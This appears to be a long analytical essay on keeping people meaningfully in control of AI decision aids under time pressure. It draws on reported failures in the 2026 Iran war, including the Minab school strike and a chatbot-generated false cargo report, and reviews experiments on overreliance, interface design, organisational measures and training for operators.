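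In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A single post, staffed around the clock, would have about 86 seconds per target to check 1,000 targets in a day. If ten posts divided the work, each would have 14.4 minutes per target. At the first month's average pace, a single post would have a little over three minutes per target.

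Checking all 1,000 items for five minutes each takes 5,000 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so finishing within a day requires at least four posts staffed without a pause, or twelve people working eight-hour shifts. The number of staff needed depends on how the work arrives and how much of it they have done beforehand.

| Situation | Minutes of checking | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items spread evenly over 24 hours, five minutes each | 5,000 | 4 |
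| As above, but 50 items look doubtful and need an extra hour each | 8,000 | 6 |
| As in the first row, but half the items arrive in the first four hours | 2,500 in those four hours | 11 during those hours |
| Staff have vetted 900 items in advance, and these need only 30 seconds each | 950 | 1 |

None of this shows how long anyone spent on a target in Iran. Most fixed targets go on a list long before a war, and staff can vet them for weeks. That makes a fast pace during the strikes much easier to defend, as long as the earlier vetting was right and is still valid. If a building's use has changed since then, someone who checks the old record for 30 seconds will only confirm the mistake.

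### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 walls separated the school from the neighbouring military compound, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. In September 2026, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They wrote that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target.

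The account of what went wrong inside the military is less certain. It comes largely from unnamed officials who described an internal Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility when that report appeared. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in October the Pentagon had still not released its findings and said the investigation was continuing.

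According to these officials, the military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The information condition had therefore been failing for years.

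NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School In Minab* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. But an image that old would date from about 2019, when the pitch and the painted walls were already there. The image may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show them. It's also possible that they were visible and people overlooked them, in which case a newer image alone might not have saved the school.

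Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming first strike compressed the work on targets in the last days before the war, and that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. But this building was a planned target, not one that appeared suddenly and left a crew a minute to decide. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished rushing to hit planned targets from responding to an attack, which leaves no time to plan. Former officers told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could then have asked for software to compare old and new images, though it is unclear whether anyone did.

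The clearest failure of skill was that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Someone who thinks the software has checked a record's age has no reason to check it again. If the officials are right, a short lesson on what Maven did and didn't check could have corrected this belief, though it wouldn't have updated the database.

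Reviewers' authority to stop the strike is harder to judge. Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have taken the site off the list had anyone identified it as a school, so a reviewer who spotted the mistake could probably have stopped the strike. But the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team, the staff best placed to spot it, from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such a review was customary but not mandatory, and the officials don't know whether it would have caught the mistake.

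Reports disagree on how much AI is to blame. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target lists and say that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be true, since people could have put the wrong entry in the database and software could then have moved it to the top of a list faster than anyone reviewed it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided on the strike by itself.

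Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command has also tightened its procedures and uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The new checks could help a great deal if they use sources outside the military's own records, since even Iranian business listings included the school. But the belief that Maven flags bad data is now partly true and therefore more tempting, so operators will have to learn which kinds of error the checks miss.

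Authority over a single target also differs from authority over the whole process. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause and order an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. An officer may therefore be able to remove one building from the target list but not to pause the other entries from the same outdated database.

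### The false report about a Chinese ship

A second case from the same war is known only from the anonymous accounts of four people familiar with the incident. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported their account that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the details.

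An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with public sources and secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard intelligence report format, and circulated it. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

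If the account is accurate, the officials who stopped the operation had enough skill and authority, and just enough time. Until then, they had lacked information about where the report came from. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it made a chatbot's guess look like a document that commanders are used to trusting. They might have questioned a crude printout of the conversation at once.

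Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term may well describe the analyst, although nobody has reported how much the analyst checked. It doesn't fit the officers who received the report if they didn't know a machine had produced it. They would have been trusting a colleague and the report's format, much as the captain of Vincennes trusted what his crew called out. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source.

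A course on automation bias would therefore have done little for commanders in this case unless they also knew which reports to question. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that, according to officials familiar with the systems, the government has no single standard for checking AI-generated information. A label stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have been a first step.

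### Machine plans and human plans at Nellis

The best argument for letting software handle more of the decision chain is that it can be faster and better than people. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, which Nellis Air Force Base's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) calls a significant step forward. War on the Rocks reports that in a two-week sprint at Nellis that year, an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, and 97% of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

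"Viable" here means that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the available forces. A viable plan may still be unwise, unlawful or aimed at the wrong place. For example, a plan to bomb a school that the database lists as a naval base could be viable.

Before the software started, its maker had also cleaned up the spreadsheets, put the data into a uniform format and converted the written material. The tool wouldn't have that help in a war, and the recorded minute doesn't include the time it took. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced people still had to find the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the plans unworkable.

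Stress may also have widened the gap. The planners were under time pressure and possibly acute stress, neither of which affects software. War on the Rocks gives no measurements of their stress, so we can't tell how much of the 48% reflects a lack of skill and how much reflects the conditions. To find out, the Air Force could give similar planners the same problem and an hour to solve it. It could also give another group ten minutes to correct the machine's plan, which is closer to how a headquarters would use the tool.

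Even with these reservations, the experiment suggests that fast software doesn't have to exclude people from decisions. If software generates a plan in one minute and people check it in ten, the plan is still ready eight minutes sooner than one that people make from scratch in 19.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Delay also kills people. A dispatcher who double-checks every recommendation on a stormy night keeps callers waiting, and an air-defence crew that waits for certainty may lose its ship. People also make many mistakes without AI, as the Minab database shows. Kahn adds that requiring human control can increase the load on someone already under stress and make accidents more likely. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, defends the military's AI systems by saying that they process information quickly while humans make the final decision about what to attack and when.

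Critics doubt that the final say is worth much at such a pace. Keating cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early AI targeting reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

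Whether to check depends on what the delay costs in the particular case. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those errors that a check catches, H the harm that one error does and D the harm that the delay of one check does. Leaving aside correct advice that the checker wrongly rejects, a check is worthwhile if

e × c × H > D

Suppose a dispatcher's AI aid is wrong on 2% of calls and her check catches half of the errors. One check in 100 prevents an error, so checking every call makes sense only if an error does more than 100 times as much harm as the delay from a check. But if 80% of the errors fall in an easily recognised tenth of the calls, 16% of the recommendations in that tenth are wrong. About one check in 12 on those calls prevents an error, so checking them is much easier to justify.

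When a missile is on its way to the ship, D is very large, and a crew may be right to act on the information it has. For a building that has stood in the same place for years, D is very small. The planners in February wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so postponing the whole attack might have been a military disadvantage. Holding back one doubtful target to check it again would have done far less harm, and most of the checking could have happened before the first aircraft took off.

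## Design measures that keep people engaged, and how well they work

If an ambulance leaves ten seconds after an AI agent picks it, even the best-trained dispatcher has no time to object. The control room could change what her screen shows, how work reaches her and what she is allowed to do. Most of these changes take up some time themselves, and researchers have rarely tested them on people under stress.

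In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured whether people follow correct AI advice and reject wrong advice, and found 22 among 729 results. Second opinions and prompts that force people to think had a positive effect. Two common types of explanation made no difference, and neither did showing how uncertain the AI was. Most of these findings rest on one or two experiments, and 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people.

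About half of the studies use a pair of ratios that separate the two sides of appropriate reliance:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected / wrong answers where the aid was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / right answers where the aid was wrong

If a nurse is wrong at first on 20 cases that the aid gets right, and corrects 15 of them, her relative AI reliance is 75%. If she is right at first on 10 cases that the aid gets wrong, and keeps her answer on 6, her relative self-reliance is 60%. A good design raises one of these measures without lowering the other.

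Researchers can calculate the ratios only if people answer before they see the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies collected these answers. But answering first is itself one of the thought-forcing prompts, so much of the evidence on other designs comes from people who had already formed their own judgment, which operators at work often haven't done.

### Deciding first, and other prompts to think

The simplest prompt hides the AI's recommendation until the operator has entered an answer, so she can see at once when the two disagree. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts that medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such prompts on people who judged nutrition with an AI's advice. Prompts such as requiring an answer first or delaying the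 advice reduced overreliance, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best.

Swaroop and colleagues tested this prompt under time pressure in their alien experiments. In the first experiment, people with timers who saw the advice alongside the puzzle gave the same answer as the assistant in 56% of the cases where it was wrong or second-best, compared with 42% for those who had to answer first. The difference was statistically significant only in the second, larger experiment. The two groups had similar overall scores in both experiments, so those who answered first must have made other mistakes or used less of the good advice.

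In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people with timers took 56 seconds per puzzle when they answered before seeing the advice and 39 seconds when they saw it at once. At that rate, answering first would take a dispatcher with 40 calls in an hour more than 11 extra minutes. The delay may be shorter for some tasks, because Fogliato and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues summarise, found no difference in time. Fogliato and colleagues also suggested that experts might pay less attention to advice once they have worked out their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues used timers but did not check whether people were stressed.

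Other prompts make people wait, or ask them to name another possible diagnosis before they accept the first. These are meant to give people time to notice doubts, but they don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three prompts failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. A designer can control how long a wait lasts, such as five seconds on each of 40 calls, or 200 seconds in total, but the operator may spend that time thinking about the next caller.

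### Showing the evidence instead of a verdict

Designers can also leave out the recommendation and show only the evidence. The operator then has to form a view, and may think of something the system doesn't take into account. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 airline pilots, who had to choose a new airport in three simulated emergencies.

In one of them, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. A tablet compared the alternatives, and its AI favoured Hanover. But the AI didn't account for air traffic, and Hanover was filling up with other flights diverted from Hamburg. Eight pilots saw a plain table of airports, and eight saw recommendations. Another eight saw hints, such as red highlights on possible problems, both in normal flight and in the emergency. The last eight saw hints in normal flight and recommendations once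 the emergency began.

| What the tablet showed | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved in another emergency, an engine failure, compared with plain data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the difference between 1 and 6 pilots was statistically significant, so the trial can't show whether hints are safer than recommendations. Still, six of the professional pilots given recommendations overlooked the traffic, a problem that most of the other pilots thought of or avoided. The two in the recommendation group who thought of it had both set the recommendations aside at first and reasoned for themselves.

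Pilots took longer with plain data in the engine failure, which was moderately urgent. In the Hamburg closure, which was not urgent, they took about as long with every version. The benefit of plain data appeared in a different emergency from the delay, so the trial can't show whether pilots in a hurry would still have thought of the traffic. The researchers did not measure stress.

Hints can also mislead people. The tablet highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, even though Berlin was a good choice. One pilot knew Berlin's runway was fine but said the red had made him look at Hanover.

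A compromise is to put the evidence next to the verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online volunteers an AI system's verdict on factual claims. The volunteers had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. Most of them (64%) opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier experiment with links to outside websites, people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

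They still used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment didn't measure how many they would have used without that access. The volunteers could also choose "do more research" without penalty, which a paramedic with two ambulances can't do. The five-minute limit added some urgency, but the researchers didn't try to induce stress.

### Stating uncertainty and the age of the data

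Showing how certain the AI is should direct people's attention to the advice that most needs checking. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, volunteers used 62.6% of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness, so the stated certainty couldn't help the volunteers decide which verdicts to use.

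Zhang (2025), the lead researcher of the pilot trial, reports in his thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, that uncertainty displays have repeatedly helped people rely on AI appropriately, but he warns that AI systems can often be wrong with high confidence. A stated certainty of 90% is useful if about 90% of the answers given that rating are right, so a control room would have to check the ratings against its own records. Reading a rating takes little time, though someone under stress may notice only the number and forget how unreliable it is.

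The age of the data is easier to state correctly, because it only takes a timestamp. Showing it should help when advice rests on outdated information, like the record of the school in Minab. For example, if an ambulance is marked "position 12 minutes old", it is clearly worth radioing the crew to check where they are. But this is an inference from how such errors arise, and the experiments on uncertainty didn't test timestamps.

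### Why explanations often fail

An explanation can make people more willing to accept the AI's advice even when the advice is wrong, although it should let them see whether the AI had good reasons. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

A dispatcher's screen might explain a call's low priority by listing twelve symptoms and the weight the model gave to each. The dispatcher would have to assess the patient herself to judge whether the weights make sense. If the screen instead highlights the caller's words "he's gone grey", she can see at once that they don't fit the low priority.

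In an experiment in Zhang's thesis, 200 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but became less effective as decisions got harder, and in the hardest cases they tended to increase overreliance. In a second experiment, with 34 people, he and his colleagues measured mental workload with scalp electrodes. People relied on the AI less appropriately when their workload was high, and explanations had no significant effect.

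This is a bad sign for emergencies, where decisions are often hard, although high workload isn't the same as stress. Explanations also take time to read. They seem most useful when they point to one or two facts that the operator can check at a glance.

### Changing how the work reaches people

A better screen can't help someone who has no time to look at it. Neerincx and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO propose six guidelines for teams of people and AI agents doing time-critical work. The examples in the last column are invented.

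| Guideline | What planners should provide | Example in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Early forecasts of events, workload and resources | At 6 p.m. the team hears that a storm will arrive at 9 and calls in two more dispatchers |
| Adaptive task allocation | Tasks that move between people and agents as urgency and workload change | The agent takes calls about minor injuries once ten callers are waiting |
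| Prepared routines | Simple rules, memory aids and rehearsed plays | Everyone knows what to do when the ambulance map freezes |
| Adaptability of informing and performing | Information in suitable doses, and work agreements | Maintenance notices disappear from the screen during the storm |
| Trust calibration | Explanations and critical questions as part of the work | The agent points out a symptom that doesn't fit its own advice |
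| Continuous monitoring | Regular checks on results, teamwork and people's condition | A supervisor looks at errors and tiredness every two hours |

The guidelines are based on the literature and two expert workshops, the second of which had 21 participants. They are reasonable proposals, but Neerincx and colleagues did not test whether teams that follow them make better decisions.

They also recommend planning in advance when people can intervene, especially in decisions with serious consequences. The agent might send most ambulances by itself but wait for the dispatcher before sending the last free one. She then doesn't have to notice under pressure that this decision is different. If three of 40 calls in an hour reach such a point and each takes 55 seconds, she spends under three minutes on them. So far, the only evidence for fixed intervention points is the reasoning behind them.

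Sorting cases has a similar purpose. It saves people's attention for recommendations that are doubtful or hard to reverse, and lets the rest through with less checking. In the closest trial that Swaroop and colleagues describe, Noti and Chen showed people an AI's prediction of reoffending only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right. This improved people's overall performance.

But changing the kind of help from case to case may confuse people. In the first alien experiment, some people received a random mix of no advice, advice with the puzzle and advice after their own answer. With timers running, they scored 65%, compared with 72% and 75% for the two groups that always got advice at the same point. This disadvantage didn't appear in the second experiment, and sorting cases by a sensible rule should work better than mixing the help at random. Sorting takes the operator almost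 no time, but she may never check a case that the rule wrongly classes as safe.

A limit on pace caps how many decisions one person can have open, so that they have time to check each one. In a luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and colleagues, people were more accurate with ten seconds per bag than with five. This supports the reasoning, although the experiment tested a deadline, not a cap. A cap also doesn't reduce the total workload. If 40 calls arrive every hour and each needs two minutes, one dispatcher can handle only 30, and the queue grows by ten calls an hour. The control room then has to add a second dispatcher, give some calls to the agent or accept that callers wait.

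Adaptive task allocation gives work to the agent when people are overloaded, which should free them for the most urgent decisions. Neerincx and colleagues cite De Greef and colleagues (2010), who found significant gains in efficiency in a real command-and-control setting. Those gains are encouraging, but they don't show whether people caught more of the automation's errors. Handing a task back also takes time, because the dispatcher has to find out what the agent did while she was busy. The system must also recognise overload, and bodily signals can be unreliable for this, as they can in an adaptive simulator. Neerincx and colleagues add that monitoring people's workload may conflict with their privacy.

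Displays can also show less when time is short. Thirty of the 32 pilots thought the tablet's main benefit was a quick overview, but six found the amount of information overwhelming. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes explanations that become shorter when sensors detect a high mental load. The design is an untested concept. One option it suggests when the AI performs badly is a reassuring explanation to restore the user's trust, which is risky because less trust would often be the right response.

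A shorter display should save reading time, but which readings it omits matters more than how many. The large screen on the USS Vincennes couldn't show altitude, the one reading that contradicted the report of a diving aircraft. An emergency display should therefore keep any reading that conflicts with the AI's advice and remove those that only repeat it.

### What the organisation allows

Some people see a problem and keep quiet. One of the pilots explained that as captain he mustn't name his preferred airport first, because the first officer would just agree. An organisation can make disagreement easier by appointing a challenger to argue against the recommendation in a given decision. Because objecting is the challenger's job, nobody has to wonder whether the objection is disloyal.

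Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the things that helped, but this supports the use of a challenger only indirectly, since a second adviser isn't necessarily a challenger. After an official inquiry criticised the case for invading Iraq in 2003, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a handbook that encourages everyone to challenge plans. Decision makers can easily ignore a challenger from outside the team, while one who has worked with the team for years may share its assumptions. A challenge takes at least a minute or two, so it is better suited to reviewing a target list or a hospital's treatment plan than to responding to an incoming missile. There is no evidence that using a challenger works with AI advice under acute stress.

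Operators also need authority to stop an action without being punished for a false alarm. Suppose a dispatcher stops ten of the agent's decisions, seven of which were right. If a wrong dispatch does four times as much harm as the delay from a stop, she has prevented 12 units of harm and caused 10. If her manager reprimands her for the seven unnecessary stops, she will learn not to intervene. The argument is strong, but it rests on arithmetic rather than trial results.

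In the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who read that they were legally responsible and would have to explain their choices did not check more than the control group. Requiring a signature under every decision may therefore achieve little. Having the dispatcher record which fact she checked, such as "asked again about breathing", might help more. That takes a few seconds per call and gives a supervisor something to review, but the note could become a routine phrase. The participants had up to ten minutes per job, so their results are weak evidence about accountability under stress.

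An organisation can also restrict when people may use an aid. This should prevent errors in situations that differ from the AI's training data, where it is likely to fail. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use an AI decision aid, and prepare to change its settings as conditions change. It also wants units to renew their certification regularly and to appoint an officer who records the AI's failures and users' mistakes. Most of this work happens before an operation, so it takes little time during one. CSET bases these recommendations on an analysis of known weaknesses rather than a trial.

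### Redesigning a hospital alarm

The following invented case combines several of these measures. A hospital uses software to predict which patients on its wards are about to deteriorate. On an average day, eight patients deteriorate and the software raises 60 alarms. Six are correct, so it misses two patients and raises 54 false alarms. For each alarm, a nurse sees "High risk: call emergency team" and can accept or dismiss the message. If she accepted every one, the emergency team would spend 20 hours a day on 20-minute visits. After a few weeks, she dismisses most alarms without looking.

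The hospital first examines its records and finds two groups of alarms. Ten a day come with dangerous readings, such as very low blood pressure, and four of these are correct. The other 50 come from a gradual rise in the predicted risk, and only two are correct.

For the first group, the new procedure requires no extra thought. The alarm goes to the nurse and the emergency team at the same time, and the team sets off unless the nurse reports a faulty reading, such as one from a sensor that has slipped off. For the second group, the nurse goes to the bedside first. Instead of a verdict, her screen now shows the two or three readings that raised the risk and how old each one is: "breathing rate 24, measured 6 minutes ago; blood test from yesterday evening". It also shows that about one in 25 alarms of this kind is correct, based on the hospital's own records.

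The screen then suggests a check that would resolve the question, such as repeating the blood test. Zhang's thesis describes a similar redesign of a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The new version proposed laboratory tests to reduce uncertainty instead of classifying patients as septic or not. He notes that it's unclear how well such designs work compared with ordinary recommendations.

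The nurse still decides first, but now before the alarm sounds. On her regular rounds, she records for each patient whether she is worried and what she would do if the patient got worse. When an alarm sounds, the screen shows her last entry beside the new readings. If she wasn't worried at noon and the breathing rate has risen since, she can see what has changed.

A bedside check takes three minutes, so checking the 50 doubtful alarms takes 150 minutes a day. Suppose the nurses recognise both of the sick patients in this group and clear 40 of the 48 others. The team then makes 20 visits a day instead of 60, and those 20 take 6 hours and 40 minutes. But a nurse may clear a patient who is ill, so the software repeats the alarm if the readings haven't improved after half an hour. If one nurse has three alarms open, the next goes to a colleague.

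Any nurse may also call the team when no alarm has sounded, and nobody may reprimand the nurse if the patient turns out to be fine. Without this rule, the two patients a day whom the software misses could be worse off than before, because the lack of an alarm would seem like permission to wait.

Before the redesign goes live, nurses should try it on a simulated night shift with interruptions, false alarms and patients the software misses. The hospital should measure how quickly the sick patients get treatment, and calculate both ratios from the nurses' earlier entries. It should also check that the nurses are actually stressed, since a design that works well when they are calm may fail under stress.

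### When there is no thought to spare

Prompts that force people to think have produced some of the best experimental results, but they depend on working memory and attention, which are scarce in an emergency. A nurse handling three alarms may type anything to get past a question. Neerincx and colleagues think agents could ask people to question automated advice, and that this may be particularly valuable under time pressure. They also want this questioning to take as little mental effort as possible. These aims conflict because people can often answer an easy question without thinking.

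Prompts may also become less effective with repeated use. In another experiment from Zhang's thesis, 47 people made 50 decisions with an AI's help. Over time they decided faster and followed more wrong advice, even when they worked in ten short sessions with breaks of at least an hour. The experiment didn't test prompts, but it suggests that a design that works in one sitting may not work after a month of night shifts.

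Answering first still reduced overreliance when Swaroop and colleagues put people under time pressure, so the objection doesn't apply in every case. But people in the study could keep working past the suggested minute per puzzle, and a warship's crew or a paramedic may have much less than a minute.

One measure is to have people think through their options before a crisis, as the nurse does on her rounds. The pilot trial gives this some support. Sixteen of the pilots could use the tablet's hints during normal flight, and some worked out where they would go if something urgent happened. When a passenger then had a heart attack over the sea, at least eight of the 16 used a plan they had already made. Pilots who had hints beforehand and then saw a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster than pilots who had only the recommendation, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.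 For many of those who had hints, the recommendation confirmed a choice they had already made.

Preparation saved time but didn't change the decision, since 31 of the 32 pilots chose the same airport, Casablanca. The recommendation may also have seemed to confirm the pilots' plans more strongly than it did, because the hints and the recommendation came from the same system. If the system's data on Casablanca had been wrong, the plans and the recommendation would probably have contained the same error.

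The plans were much less useful in the other two emergencies. Only two pilots visibly used one after the engine failure, because handling the engine took several minutes and the aircraft had flown on by then. Again, only two did when Hamburg closed. Most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but now they had plenty of time and needed an airport close to their destination.

Crews can plan before a crisis, but someone still has to notice during the crisis whether the plan fits. Crews could make this easier by writing down the few facts each plan depends on. A pilot might note "Casablanca if we need a hospital within 40 minutes and the runway is open", and a target reviewer "strike only if an image from this week shows no civilians". Under stress, they would then have to check two facts instead of rethinking the whole decision. To test this, researchers could have crews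 prepare such plans, confirm that the crews are stressed during the exercises, and change one of the facts in half of them.

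## What studies of training have and have not tested

Suppose a control room runs a one-day course that teaches dispatchers to catch their AI aid's errors. That evening, the dispatchers rate the course 4.7 out of 5 and say they trust the aid more. They also reject 16 of 20 wrong recommendations, up from 8 that morning. Their manager still doesn't know whether they will catch an error during a storm six months later.

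To know that, she needs evidence of transfer and retention. Transfer means applying what was learned in training to new situations and to real work. Retention is how much of it people keep over time. A dispatcher may show one without the other. After practising on heart attacks that the aid had ranked too low, she shows transfer if she also notices a stroke that it has ranked too low, and retention if she can still spot the heart attacks half a year later.

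The manager can't judge either from that evening's results. People can enjoy a course that teaches them little, and the stressed officers in the number-guessing game reported more trust in their AI partners without relying on them more. Scores in the session can even be misleading, as they were for the pilots who practised unpredictable failures.

A fair retention test needs new calls, because dispatchers may remember the answers to old ones. It also needs a comparison group that did not take the course, since six months of ordinary work can also change how people perform. If the instructor tells everyone their mistakes at a three-month test, the six-month test measures the effect of that feedback as well as the course.

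### Five questions for each kind of training

An operator who uses AI in emergencies would want to know whether a study of training used a current AI system, whether the participants were professionals, were under stress and got wrong advice, and whether the researchers tested them again months later. In the table, "no" means only that the studies named in that row did not do this.

| Training and studies | Current AI system | Stress | Professionals | Wrong advice | Months later |
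|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress exposure training (Driskell and colleagues; the Navy's final trial; the light-aircraft trial) | No | Yes, but not confirmed in the Navy trial | Only in the Navy trial | No | No |
| A 20-hour course on AI (the trial with 44 physicians) | Yes, a language model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A written warning (Kupfer and colleagues) | No, ratings with built-in errors | No | No, mostly students | Yes | No |
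| Feedback and a reward (Shaw and Nave) | Yes, a chat assistant told to err | No | No | Yes | No |
| Failure exposure (Bahner and colleagues) | No, older automation | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coordination or calibration training (Johnson, Demir and colleagues) | No, a person following a script | Time limits only | No | Yes, the "agent" made mistakes | No |
| A model card or a practice round (Bowers and colleagues) | No, a rule-based agent | Time limits only | No | No | No |
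| Unpredictable practice (Landman and colleagues) | No | Surprise only | Yes, pilots | No | No |

No study in the table has five clear yeses. One that does may still exist, especially as armed forces don't publish everything they test. Finding each yes in a different study would not be enough, because training that works with calm physicians or with stressed novices may still fail with stressed physicians.

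Although the row for physicians looks the most complete, everyone in that trial had taken the course, so the trial could not test whether the course reduced automation bias. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites what is apparently the same trial, by Qazi and colleagues, as evidence that training in AI literacy did not eliminate the bias. That is a fair reading, but the course could still have reduced the bias substantially.

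The last column, retention, has the fewest results. The closest is an old finding that soldiers who overlearned how to reassemble a machine gun made fewer errors eight weeks later. That task is the same every time, whereas an AI aid's errors may change with its next update.

### Testing nurses and AI together

Since 2020 a group at Ohio State University has worked on a method called Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with an AI system when its advice is good, mediocre or poor. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe the approach and its largest test so far. In outline, a test goes like this:

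1. The testers collect realistic cases with known outcomes. They include some that the AI handles well, some that it handles indifferently and some that it gets badly wrong.
2. People from the profession that will use the system work through cases without it and with it.
3. The testers score each judgement against what really happened.
4. They compare performance with and without the AI separately for each level of AI performance.
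5. The organisation uses the results to accept the system, reject it or pay for more work on it.

The fourth step matters because average accuracy can rise even when an aid causes far more errors on one kind of case. Suppose an aid raises nurses' accuracy from 80% to 90% on 19 of 20 cases and lowers it from 80% to 20% on the twentieth. Average accuracy rises to 86.5%, but nurses now miss four out of five patients like the twentieth, up from one in five.

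In the nursing test, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses acted as if they were monitoring patients remotely. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases, with vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest. They had no AI help in some cases, and in others they saw a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, notes that marked relevant data, or both.

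When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. Adding the notes to a prediction made no significant difference. Notes alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. Neither Morey and colleagues' article nor the university's statement gives figures for mediocre predictions.

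A fall of 120% sounds impossible, but it can happen if the score is a difference. Suppose nurses working alone give emergency patients an average concern of 7 and the others 4, a gap of 3 points. If misleading predictions change these to 4 and 4.6, the gap is −0.6, which is 120% lower. The nurses would now be slightly more worried about the wrong patients. (The figures are invented, and the researchers may have calculated their score differently.)

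When the AI gave a misleading prediction, nurses got cases wrong that they found easy by themselves. They didn't make up for the AI's mistakes on these cases, even though the two had different strengths and could have covered for each other.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) presents the study as evidence that good AI and brief training for staff aren't enough to keep patients safe. One reason Morey and colleagues give is that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers don't attribute this to laziness or to a conscious decision to let the AI judge. They add that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI mistake, and that notes contradicting the prediction had little influence compared with the solid red bar that displayed it.

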